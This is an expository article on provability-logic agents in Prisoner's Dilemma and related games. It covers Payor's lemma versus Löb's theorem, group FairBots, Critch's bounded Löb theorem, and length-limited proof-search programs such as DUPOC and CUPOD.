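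In the 2026 discussion, Payor came to prefer □(a → b) after all, and suspected that supposing □a was a bit of a hack. The post's author defended □a, arguing that opponents in these games respond to what they can prove about you rather than to what you do. They disagreed about how best to represent a choice, which can't be settled within GL because both rules give the same program.

### Where the two rules differ

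The proof of equivalence uses Löb's axiom and □p → □□p, so the rules need not be equivalent in a logic that lacks one of them. *Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) studies notions of provability for which Löb's theorem holds as a rule of inference but the law □p → □□p does not. Equations with every p inside a box still have at most one solution there, but □b need not be the solution to Payor's equation.

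For an example, take a chain in which each world sees only the world directly below it, and an opponent whose cooperation varies as follows:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent, b | true | false | false | false | false |
| FairBot, □b | true | true | false | false | false |
| Payor's rule, a ↔ □(□a → b) | true | true | false | false | true |

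World 4 sees only world 3. At world 3, □a is false because a is false at world 2, so □a → b is true. Payor's program therefore cooperates at world 4, even though □b is false there. Necessitation and distribution are enough to prove that two such programs cooperate with each other, but proving that the program cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate also requires □p → □□p.

The rule works even less well for knowledge. Suppose Row cooperates if and only if Row knows that Column would cooperate on knowing that Row does, and Column follows the matching rule:

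a ↔ K_Row(K_Column a → b) and b ↔ K_Column(K_Row b → a).

If these rules hold at every world, the three-step argument above is valid in S5, so both players cooperate. This improves on two players who each cooperate only when they know that the other does, since they might both defect. But if Column always defects and this is common knowledge, Row's rule becomes a ↔ K_Row ¬K_Column a. In a model with one world, Row would then cooperate if and only if Row didn't, and larger S5 models also lead to a contradiction. S5 players can run into this problem because they know what they don't know, whereas by incompleteness PA, if consistent, can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA.

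### Proving that a program defects

Against DefectBot, Payor's rule becomes a ↔ □¬□a, whose solution in GL is □⊥. The program therefore defects if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove that it does, because that would mean proving that some statement has no proof. The same is true of the original FairBot.

This undermines a version of PrudentBot that the author proposed in the discussion. It cooperates if PA proves both that its provable cooperation would make the opponent cooperate and that its provable defection would make the opponent defect:

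a ↔ □((□a → b) ∧ (□¬a → ¬b)).

At world 0, □a and □¬a are both true, so the condition inside the outer box requires b to be both true and false. No opponent can satisfy it there, so a is false at every later world. The program therefore defects against everyone, including itself. Its author noticed the problem in the match with FairBot and said it seemed fatal.

Adding consistency assumptions can't make the idea work. The program's action depends only on how its opponent treats it, so it has rank 0, and Barasz and colleagues proved that any rank-0 modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. The same theorem applies to SharkBot, which another reader proposed to cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot without consulting DefectBot.

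Payor suggested comparing the lengths of proofs instead. His program would look for a proof that mutual cooperation is available, then search somewhat longer for a proof that it could defect and still receive cooperation. The limit on the extra search is meant to let opponents verify that the program won't switch to defecting. Such a program isn't a modal agent, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but Payor warned that he hadn't properly checked the idea.

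The post's author now wants to start from an algorithm with two parts: a "quant" that would search for proofs about the consequences of each action, and a "manager" that would act on the quant's reports. A prudent manager cooperates only if the quant reports that the opponent's action will match the manager's. Proving that the quant can't find a contradictory report first still requires assuming consistency.

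### Replacing proof with probability

According to the reference page *Payor's Lemma*, the lemma is appealing partly because it may extend to uncertain agents in a way that Löb's theorem doesn't. For such agents, the box stands for a degree of belief, so □p might mean "p has probability at least 0.9".

Distribution fails on this reading. Suppose p and q are both true with probability 0.8, only p is true with probability 0.1, and neither is true with probability 0.1. Then p and p → q each have probability 0.9, but q has probability only 0.8. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, from March 2023, also argues that full distribution doesn't make sense for probabilistic beliefs.

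Payor's proof applies distribution only at line 2, to an implication that is already a theorem. If p provably implies q, then q is at least as probable as p, so that step remains valid. Necessitation also remains valid if the agent's theory proves that theorems have probability 1. The proof of Löb's theorem, by contrast, distributes the box over □s → p, which has not yet been proved, and also needs □s → □□s.

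Löb's axiom also fails for probabilities. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* calls □p "belief" and □(□p → p) "trust", meaning belief that one's belief in p is reliable. In GL the two are equivalent. But suppose someone gives p a probability of 0.1 and knows this. They are certain that □p is false, and therefore certain of □p → p, so they have trust without belief. The equivalence between Payor's rule and FairBot's depends on Löb's axiom, so it may not hold for uncertain agents.

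The March 2023 post conjectured that some version of the lemma holds in many theories of probability that can describe their own probabilities, but called its theorem "only very limited evidence" for this. In November 2023, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* claimed that a version holds in one such theory and that a form of group cooperation follows. Its author added a note in October 2024 that the framing was somewhat confused and that readers shouldn't take it literally, but stood by some of the core intuitions.

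DefectBot remains a problem for uncertain agents. Payor's rule against it is still a ↔ □¬□a. An agent with exact knowledge of its own probabilities can't follow this rule without contradicting itself. If it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to a, it would be certain that □a is true, so it would be certain that it would defect. If it assigned a lower probability to a, it would be certain that □a is false, so it would be certain that it would cooperate. Any probabilistic theory that allows an agent to follow this rule must therefore leave the agent somewhat unsure of its own beliefs.

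*Comparing Payor and Loeb* also looks for a general method of making decisions. The Löbian method is to search for the best provable consequence of each action and take the action whose consequence is best. This method is fragile because whether two agents cooperate can depend on whether they use PA or PA+1, even if both are almost certain that both theories are sound. The hope is that a method based on Payor's lemma would cope better with uncertainty, but the post doesn't yet give one for the probabilistic case.

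## What changes with three or more players?

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for equilibrium become much stricter with a third player, while the proof that FairBots cooperate barely changes. But in a group, unlike in a pair, one defector might end cooperation among the others, and some members might do better by leaving others out.

### FairBot in a group

In one five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2.5 and raises each of the other four players' payoffs by 1. Defection dominates, because cooperating only lowers a player's own payoff. But each player gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 if all five cooperate, compared with 0 if all defect.

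Each program now reads the texts of all the others. The group version of FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a PA proof that all the others cooperate. Let a_i mean that player i cooperates, and let E mean that everyone does. Each of these lines is a theorem of PA:

1. □(everyone except i cooperates) → a_i, for each player i, from the programs' texts.
2. □E → □(everyone except i cooperates), because E implies that the others cooperate.
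3. □E → a_i, for each player i, from lines 1 and 2.
4. □E → E, by combining line 3 for all the players.
5. E, by Löb's theorem from line 4.

The argument works for any number of players. Programs that simulate each other have more trouble with three or more players because each simulation may start several more, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out.

Now suppose player 5 submits DefectBot. The others cooperate only if PA proves that player 5 cooperates. Since player 5 defects, a_i is equivalent to □⊥ for each of the others, and all four defect. The other four also defect if player 5 cooperates on condition that PA is consistent. In that case player 5 does cooperate, but PA can't prove it.

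This strictness makes five FairBots a program equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, PA cannot prove that the program cooperates, so the others defect too and that player gets 0 instead of 1.5. A player who switches to another program that cooperates still gets at most 1.5.

PrudentBot is harder to extend. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines modal agents for any number of players. These agents can check what the others provably do, and what they would do if a simpler program took the agent's place. A prudent program could therefore check how the others would treat DefectBot, but it could be written to require that all of them defect against it or that only one does.

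Suppose the prudent program plays with one FairBot and one CooperateBot, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5. If the program requires both to defect against DefectBot, CooperateBot fails the test. The program then defects, so FairBot defects too, and each gets 1 from CooperateBot. If it requires only one to defect, FairBot passes, all three cooperate, and each gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. But if cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1.5, all three get only 0.5 each by cooperating, and the stricter test is better for the program. Exploiting CooperateBot always raises the program's payoff when they are the only two players, but can lower it when there is a third, because the third player may respond to it.

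### How many defectors to tolerate

A less strict program cooperates if at least m other players provably cooperate. With five players, m = 4 gives the group version of FairBot, and m = 0 gives CooperateBot. At world 0 of the chain of worlds, everything is provable, so all these programs cooperate. At each later world, a program cooperates if there are at least m other players who cooperated at every lower world.

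If player 5 is DefectBot and the other four players have the same threshold, these players cooperate:

| Threshold | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | all four | all four | all four | all four |
| m = 4 | all four | nobody | nobody | nobody |

Each of the four players sees the other three cooperate at world 0. That is enough if m = 3, so all four keep cooperating, but if m = 4 it falls one short and all four defect from world 1 on.

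The players may also have different thresholds, perhaps because they lose different amounts by cooperating. A player who loses 0.5 gains overall if one other player cooperates, but a player who loses 3.5 needs four others to cooperate. The following table lists the cooperating players by their thresholds. Player 5 is still DefectBot.

| Thresholds | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | From then on |
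|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | nobody |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the first row, the player who needs four others drops out at world 1. The player who needs three then has only two cooperating partners and drops out too, and so on until nobody cooperates. Three of the four players would have tolerated a single defector, but one DefectBot still ends all cooperation. If player 5 had been CooperateBot, everyone would have had four cooperating partners at world 0, and all five would have cooperated. In the second row, the two players with threshold 1 support each other, so both keep cooperating.

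A group is self-supporting if each member's threshold is no higher than the number of other members. The largest self-supporting group cooperates, and everyone else defects. Its members all cooperate at world 0, and if they have cooperated at every world so far, each has enough partners to cooperate at the next. Conversely, once the set of cooperators stops changing, each cooperator must have enough partners among the others, so the final set is self-supporting. There is only one largest group, because combining two self-supporting groups gives another.

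The group that cooperates is the k players with the lowest thresholds, where k is the largest number such that the kth-lowest threshold is at most k − 1. If the players acted on knowledge instead of provability, S5 would also allow smaller groups. For example, if four players each had a threshold of 3, S5 would allow either all four or none of them to cooperate.

It can matter whether a program needs a proof that somebody cooperates or a proof that a particular player does. Suppose one player cooperates if PA is consistent and another cooperates if PA is inconsistent. PA proves that one of them cooperates, but it can't prove which. A third player who needs only a proof that somebody cooperates will cooperate, while one who needs a proof about a particular player will defect. This difference disappears when each of the other players either uses a threshold or always takes the same action,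 because a player who defects at one world then never cooperates at a later one.

Tolerating one defector lets the rest of the group keep cooperating, but it also gives each player a reason to defect. Suppose again that each player loses 2.5 by cooperating. If all five players use m = 3, they all cooperate and get 1.5 each. Any one of them can switch to DefectBot and get 4, because the other four will still cooperate and get 0.5 each. So five programs with m = 3 are not a program equilibrium, although five with m = 4 are.

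Four programs with m = 3 and one DefectBot are also an equilibrium. DefectBot already gets the highest possible payoff, and if any of the four stopped cooperating, the other three would stop too. Every player would like to be the one who submits DefectBot, but if two players do, nobody cooperates and all five get 0. We can use provability logic to work out what happens once the players have chosen their thresholds, but not to decide who should accept the lower payoff.

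### Critch's group theorem

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* takes a different approach, in which each member checks whether the group as a whole is trustworthy. The theorem concerns three agents, and the letters A, B and C also stand for the statements that they cooperate. E is the statement A ∧ B ∧ C. Each agent has its own proof system, which must include everything that PA proves. □_A X means that A's system proves X, and □_B and □_C work in the same way. □_E X means that all three systems prove X. The agents' behaviour must satisfy three conditions:

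1. □_A(□_E E → E) → A
2. □_B(□_E E → E) → B
3. □_C(□_E E → E) → C

If these conditions are theorems, then so is E. Together they mean that if all three systems prove □_E E → E, then all three agents cooperate. By the definition of □_E, this is □_E(□_E E → E) → E, so E follows by Payor's lemma.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □E → E as a statement that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Each member cooperates after verifying that the group is trustworthy in this sense. A reader of *Comparing Payor & Löb* compared this rule to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project on condition that others do. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded.

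Critch also mentions an alternative in which the agents reason about each other individually. He says that it works too, but that the proof has A thinking about what B thinks about what C thinks. Payor sets out strategies of this sort in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*:

- A cooperates if □(□A → B ∧ C).
- B cooperates if □(□B → A ∧ C).
- C cooperates if □(□C → A ∧ B).

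Payor's proof removes one player at a time. If we assume □C, then A's and B's conditions depend only on each other, so both cooperate. This shows that □C → A ∧ B. C's condition is therefore met, so C cooperates, and then A and B do too.

Kripke models show how deep this reasoning has to go. Suppose that the agents cooperate only under these conditions and that A is false at some world. That world must see a world w1 where □A is true but B or C is false. Say B is false. Then w1 sees a world w2 where □B is true but A or C is false. A is true at w2 because □A is true at w1, so C is false there. Then w2 sees a world w3 where □C is true but A or B is false. B is true at w3 because □B is true at w2. A is also true there, because □A at w1 makes A true at every world reachable from w1. This is a contradiction, so A is true everywhere. Each extra player makes the argument one world deeper, whereas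 the argument about E always takes two steps.

The last step used the law □p → □□p, which Payor's lemma doesn't need. Without this law, his three strategies no longer guarantee cooperation. A counterexample has three worlds arranged in a circle, each seeing only the next. Only B defects at the first world, only C at the second, and only A at the third. All three rules hold at every world, even though somebody always defects. Critch's conditions would rule this out, so the joint statement is an improvement in logics that lack the law.

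If all the agents use PA and cooperate only when their condition is met, Critch's rule and Payor's both reduce to A ↔ □(B ∧ C), the group version of FairBot. In Critch's case, Löb's axiom turns □(□E → E) into □E, or □(A ∧ B ∧ C). The A inside the box then adds nothing, because □(B ∧ C) already solves A ↔ □(A ∧ B ∧ C). Critch puts the advantage at about six lines of logic instead of eighteen, but the eighteen include a proof of Löb's theorem.

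Payor's simplest arrangement for groups gives the decision to a shared process X. A, B and C each cooperate if □X, and X activates if and only if □(□X → A ∧ B ∧ C). The members' rules guarantee □X → A ∧ B ∧ C, so X activates and everyone cooperates. If one member is DefectBot, X stays inactive and the others are safe. But the members check only X, so if someone replaced it with a process that always activates, each member would cooperate whatever the others did. Payor warns that such arrangements are open to manipulation when the checking is unreliable, and doesn't always prefer them to having everyone check for themselves.

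*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* gives a version for uncertain agents in which each member can require a different degree of confidence that the group will cooperate. The group cooperates once the evidence that it will do so meets the highest of these thresholds. The thresholds set how probable cooperation must be, not how many members must cooperate, so the group still needs everyone, unlike the programs that tolerate some defectors.

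### What the players' theories must share

The FairBots in a group can search for proofs in different theories, just as two FairBots can. Barasz and colleagues explain that the players need a common core, a theory S for which Löb's theorem holds. Every player's theory must prove everything that S proves, and S must be able to prove that this is so. If S proves that everyone cooperates, then every player's theory proves it too, so the Löbian argument works in S.

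In the example of FairBots that use PA+1 and PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, S is PA, because the two theories have only PA's theorems in common. If PA+1 proves p, then PA proves that p follows from PA's consistency. If the other theory also proves p, then PA proves that p follows from PA's inconsistency. PA is either consistent or not, so PA proves p outright.

The same reasoning explains Critch's □_E. If each agent's system adds finitely many axioms to PA, all three systems prove a statement exactly when PA proves it with one further axiom, which says that A's extra axioms are all true, or B's are, or C's are. Readers of the post also discussed systems that add infinitely many axioms, where one solution is to add a separate axiom of this form for every choice of finitely many axioms from each system. The theorem requires only necessitation and distribution, which □_E inherits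 from the three systems, so □_E doesn't have to describe a single theory.

Critch's rule has a weakness when the systems differ in strength. Suppose A uses PA+1, B uses PA, and C is DefectBot, which we can also count as using PA. E is false because C defects, and PA can prove this. So □_E E → E amounts to the claim that the three systems don't all prove a falsehood. PA+1 proves this because the consistency of PA is one of its axioms. A therefore cooperates, while B and C defect. Payor had reassured readers of the post that PA can't prove that any statement is unprovable in PA, but PA+1 can.

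The example shows that an agent following Critch's rule may be exploitable. It doesn't contradict his theorem, which assumes that all three agents satisfy the conditions. Group FairBots can't be exploited this way, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof in its own theory that the others actually cooperate. Alternatively, all the members could search for proofs only in the theory they share, which can't prove its own consistency.

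### Choosing among several good outcomes

The FairBot idea works in many games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. The fallback can be any Nash equilibrium of the original game, and the plan can be any outcome that gives every player at least as much as the fallback. Each program plays its part in the plan if it proves that all the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the fallback. By Löb's theorem, they all follow the plan. If one player submits a program that departs from the plan, the others find no proof and play the fallback, against which that player can get no more than the plan would have given. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses a more elaborate version of this construction for games with any number of players.

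However, the programs need to have the same plan, and it isn't enough for each to be flexible. Recall the game in which Row prefers both players to choose A, Column prefers both to choose B, and they get nothing unless they agree. Suppose Row chooses A if PA proves that Column chooses A, otherwise B if PA proves that Column chooses B, and otherwise neither. Suppose Column does the same but tries B first.

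| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | A | B | neither | neither |
| Column | B | A | neither | neither |

At world 0 every search succeeds, so each program chooses its favourite outcome. At world 1, each finds that the other has chosen differently and switches to the other's favourite. By world 2, neither has chosen the same outcome at every lower world, so both of each program's searches fail. Both players get nothing, even though both programs would have accepted either outcome. If both had tried A first, they would have agreed on A. So the players need a common order in which to try the outcomes, and choosing that order is the same bargaining problem.

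A lottery would be one way to share the advantage. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that players who choose their programs independently can still produce any joint lottery over outcomes. One player draws an outcome at random and submits a program that plays that player's part in it. The program's actions at the lowest worlds, which don't affect its final action, encode the other players' parts. The other programs decode these parts and play them.

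The post applies a related idea to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 10 and mutual cooperation yields only 2. If each player has an even chance of being the one who exploits the other, each has an expected payoff of 5. The post constructs an equilibrium with this result, but the equilibrium requires agents of unlimited rank. A lottery can make an agreement fairer, but the players still have to agree on the lottery.

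Later work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, which Levine describes, tries instead to make disagreement less harmful. Suppose people would otherwise tell their agents to play a game as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether these people can change the agents' options and incentives so that none of the people ends up worse off, without having to predict how the agents will play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. For example, if two agents might fight over a prize, their owners could replace the fight with something that the agents treat as equally bad but that harms the owners less. This wouldn't determine who gets the prize.

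### Coalitions

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching strategies alone. A strong Nash equilibrium also requires that no group of players can do better by switching together. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together.

Five group FairBots pass it when cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2.5. Suppose some players switch programs together and the five no longer all cooperate. Any remaining FairBots will defect, so at most four players cooperate, all of them in the coalition, and each gets at most 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0. Either way, someone in the coalition gets less than the 1.5 each player gets when all five cooperate. Taking turns to defect wouldn't help, because each act of cooperation takes 2.5 from one player and gives the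 others 4 in total, so the players' combined payoff is highest when everyone cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit Monderer and Tennenholtz's *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), in which players can let a trusted mediator act for them, with an earlier answer to the problem of defecting coalitions in such games.

Barasz and colleagues listed dividing a fixed prize by majority among their open problems, because it is easy to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate but harder to imagine three agreeing on shares. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives the example of three pirates with ten gold coins. Each proposes a division, and if at least two propose the same one, they carry it out. Otherwise the treasure goes overboard.

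Suppose the three pirates divide the ten coins 4, 3 and 3. The two with 3 coins can agree on 0, 5 and 5 instead. The pirate who now has nothing can then offer one of them 6 and keep 4, which leaves the other with nothing. In any division, somebody gets at least 4 coins, and the other two can take those coins and each gain at least 2. So the game has no strong Nash equilibrium.

Reading each other's programs doesn't help the pirates. FairBots can deter a coalition in the five-player game because the coalition needs their cooperation. Two pirates don't need anything from the third, so the third's program can prove exactly what they are about to do but can't stop them. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that the problem remains even if the programs can randomize.

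The post suggests that expecting a solution to this kind of shifting alliance may be unreasonable, and asks instead whether every game between randomizing modal agents has an equilibrium such that no other outcome is better for every player. Its author thought this plausible but couldn't prove it. One reader doubted that the question was worth pursuing with modal agents, and preferred to study agents that assign probabilities to statements they haven't yet proved.

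## What happens when proofs may only be so long?

In provability logic, □p is true if p has a proof of any length. A program that has to halt needs a limit k on the length of the proofs it considers. With such a limit, FairBot becomes DUPOC(k), "defect unless proof of cooperation". Many of GL's results about these programs still hold with the limit, but some matches have different outcomes, and the outcomes of others depend on an open problem in logic.

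Critch and colleagues define a counterpart, CUPOD(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it. Against DefectBot, CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0, because ten characters are too few for any proof that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

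### The laws of provability with lengths attached

Let □_k p mean "p has a proof of at most k characters". Counting characters is better than counting lines, because a single line can be too long for any computer to store. The laws of GL that combine or inspect proofs now have a cost:

| Law in GL | Version with lengths |
|---|---|
| If p is a theorem, so is □p | If p has a proof of length k, then □_k p has a proof of length at most E(k) |
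| □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | □_a(p → q) → (□_b p → □_(a+b+c) q) |
| □p → □□p | □_k p → □_E(k) □_k p |

The constant c covers the few characters needed to join two proofs. Two proofs that each just fit within k characters combine into one that is too long. E(k) is the number of characters a theory needs to confirm that a proof of k characters is correct.

Limiting proof length also makes some new things provable. There is no sentence that PA can prove to be unprovable in PA. But there are only finitely many strings of at most k characters, so for any particular k, PA can prove, by checking each one, that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. PA therefore proves □_k(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 for each k. If Löb's theorem held for each k separately, PA would prove 0 = 1, so a version of the theorem for limited proofs needs stronger assumptions.

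### Critch's bounded Löb theorem

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, found a suitable assumption, and published a journal version in 2019. The theorem concerns a formula p(k) that contains a number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself", and it requires a single proof that covers every k. Suppose a theory T proves:

for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

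Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The length limit f(k) may be k itself. The sentence 0 = 1 is no longer a counterexample, because a single proof covering every k would be a proof that T is consistent.

T must be able to describe every computable function, write the number k in about log k characters (as binary notation does), and introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof. Confirming proofs must also take little enough work that E, applied to any fixed multiple of log k, eventually falls below f(k). Critch expected E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems, because a computer can check a well-organised proof in time proportional to its length.

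The proof follows Löb's but also keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) eventually stays far below f(k). The diagonal lemma gives a formula s(k) that T proves equivalent to "if s(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose s(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. T can confirm this in at most E(g(k)) characters.
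2. By the definition of s(k), p(k) follows. Joining the pieces gives a proof of p(k), which for large k is shorter than f(k).
3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. So if s(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. This is just what s(k) states, so s(k) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove s(k) for all large k at once, in some fixed number of characters. Applying the result to a particular k takes only about log k more. For large k the total is below g(k), so s(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
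5. By steps 3 and 4, p(k) is true for all large k.

The limit doesn't block the argument (step 4). One trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write, so a proof about DUPOC(10¹²) can be far shorter than the trillion characters the program's limit allows.

### DUPOC and CUPOD against themselves

Let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates. T can prove this implication for all k from the program's text. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k, and DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself once k is large enough.

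Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do. They had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups, and around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

The same argument with C and D exchanged shows that CUPOD(k) defects against itself for large k. A proof that it will defect makes it defect, even though it looks like the nicer program because it never defects against a cooperator and cooperates when it finds no proof of defection. Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for institutions that are about to open their procedures to each other. If two of them cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, transparency may end their cooperation, so they would do better to first adopt a rule like DUPOC's.

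The two players don't need the same text or the same limit. Critch proved that any two programs cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, provided that both limits are large enough and each program searches further when its opponent's text is longer. If E(k) is proportional to k, 7ℓ² extra characters are enough for an opponent whose text has ℓ characters, or 7 million for a text of 1,000. DUPOC still defects against a program that cooperates if the program's text is too complicated for a proof of its cooperation to fit within the limit.

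A similar result holds for programs that act randomly. Suppose each of two identical programs cooperates with probability q if it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and otherwise defects. If k is large and q is at least 0.5, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random draws are independent.

Critch also considers two FairBots with length limits that run on separate computers and print their actions at the same moment. The first finds its proof and settles on cooperating before the second has printed anything. Even so, the second can't get 3 instead of 2 by printing D while the first cooperates. A program that printed D would have been a different program, and the first would have found no proof that it cooperates.

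### A concrete proof system

Critch's theorem covers any theory that meets his assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues instead chose one system, S, and proved what they needed about it. S consists of PA, two constants that name the actions C and D, and an axiom about those constants. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

In 2022, Critch and colleagues assumed a linear bound on the work needed to confirm a proof, so doubling the proof's length would at most double the bound. For S, Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16, under which doubling the length could multiply the work by 65,536. This weaker bound is still enough, because the Löbian argument only requires confirming proofs whose length is about a power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k.

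The required k may be very large. Even ignoring all constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k reaches about 3 × 10³². This limits what the proof guarantees, and Critch's reasons for expecting a much smaller overhead still stand. But Duclaux and colleagues don't compute a threshold for DUPOC's cooperation with itself, so "for large k" means only that some large enough k exists.

Other results hold for every k. DUPOC(k) always defects against DefectBot, for instance, because S is sound.

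### Programs that look for a conditional

DUPOC needs an outright proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation". It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and defects if it finds none. Without a limit on proof length, this is Payor's rule a ↔ □(a → b), which GL proves equivalent to FairBot's. With a large enough limit, CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with DUPOC.

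DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues showed that that answer is wrong, because for large k DIMCID(k) defects against every opponent.

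Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent defects. DIMCID looks for a proof of ¬p → q, which is true whenever p is true. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore yields a proof of the conditional, and finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID does defect, whatever q is. It defects even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and gets a payoff of 3.

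CIMCIC uses the same kind of conditional but avoids this problem. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would make its conditional provable too, so CIMCIC would cooperate. Since S is sound, no such proof exists.

The correction also settles the match between DUPOC and DIMCID, which the 2022 paper left open. DIMCID defects, so DUPOC finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and defects too. Exchanging C and D in CIMCIC gives a different program, DIMDID ("defect if my defection implies defection"), which does cooperate with CooperateBot.

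### DUPOC against CUPOD

If the proof searches have no length limit, a few lines of GL determine the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD. Let d mean that DUPOC cooperates and c mean that CUPOD cooperates. Then d ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬d.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | true | false | false | false |
| c | false | true | true | true |

DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. PA can't prove that DUPOC defects, because that would mean proving that some sentence has no proof. CUPOD therefore finds no proof of defection and cooperates. PA can't prove that CUPOD's search fails either, so DUPOC finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

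This explanation no longer works when both programs have a limit k, because a theory can then prove that a search fails. If DUPOC(k) found a short enough proof that CUPOD(k)'s search fails, it would cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC still defects and CUPOD still cooperates. They considered the argument that the two programs look like mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But they noted that the symmetry is imperfect, because swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. For example, if a theory codes C as 0 and D as 1, a proof about one action might be shorter than the matching proof about the other.

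Duclaux and colleagues designed S to make the symmetry exact. The axiom about the two action constants states that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. S includes this axiom in both orders. Now take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout:

- The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, so they stay the same.
- The axiom about the actions turns into its other version, which is also an axiom.
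- The rules of inference work the same way for every constant.

The result is a correct proof of the exchanged sentence, with exactly the same number of symbols.

A sentence about a program has to name it, usually by its code number, but exchanging the two constants wouldn't change that number. In S, a program's name is therefore an expression that may contain the constants. Exchanging them gives the name of the program whose text has C and D exchanged. This turns DUPOC(k) into CUPOD(k) and vice versa.

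Suppose DUPOC(k) finds a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it. Exchanging the constants gives an equally long proof that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k). CUPOD(k) looks for such a proof, so it finds this one and defects. But then S has proved a falsehood, which is impossible because S is sound. So DUPOC(k) finds no proof and defects. CUPOD(k) finds no proof either, because exchanging the constants in it would give DUPOC(k) a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates. Therefore, for every k, CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0, while DUPOC(k) gets 3.

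The argument requires the exchange to keep proofs exactly the same length. If it added even a few symbols, DUPOC might find a proof just within the limit whose counterpart was too long for CUPOD, and both would cooperate. The result is therefore about S and doesn't automatically extend to every reasonable proof system.

The limits also have to be equal. Suppose CUPOD has the limit n and DUPOC a limit m so large that m takes more than n digits to write. Any sentence that names DUPOC(m) is then longer than n symbols, and so is any proof of it. CUPOD(n) therefore can't find a proof that DUPOC(m) defects, so it cooperates. This reasoning can easily be written as a short proof, so for large m DUPOC(m) finds it and cooperates too. GL represents this match the same way as the one with equal limits, because it doesn't record how long proofs are.

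### What it costs to show that a search failed

Some opponents cooperate only because their own search failed. To cooperate with one, DUPOC(k) needs a proof, at most k symbols long, that a search of length k found nothing. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that such a short proof doesn't always exist. AntiBot plays against itself and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

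If AntiBot found a proof in S that it defects, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So AntiBot finds no such proof and defects. The statement "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof in S of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails can't be much shorter than k symbols, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof that AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is a length-limited version of Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability.

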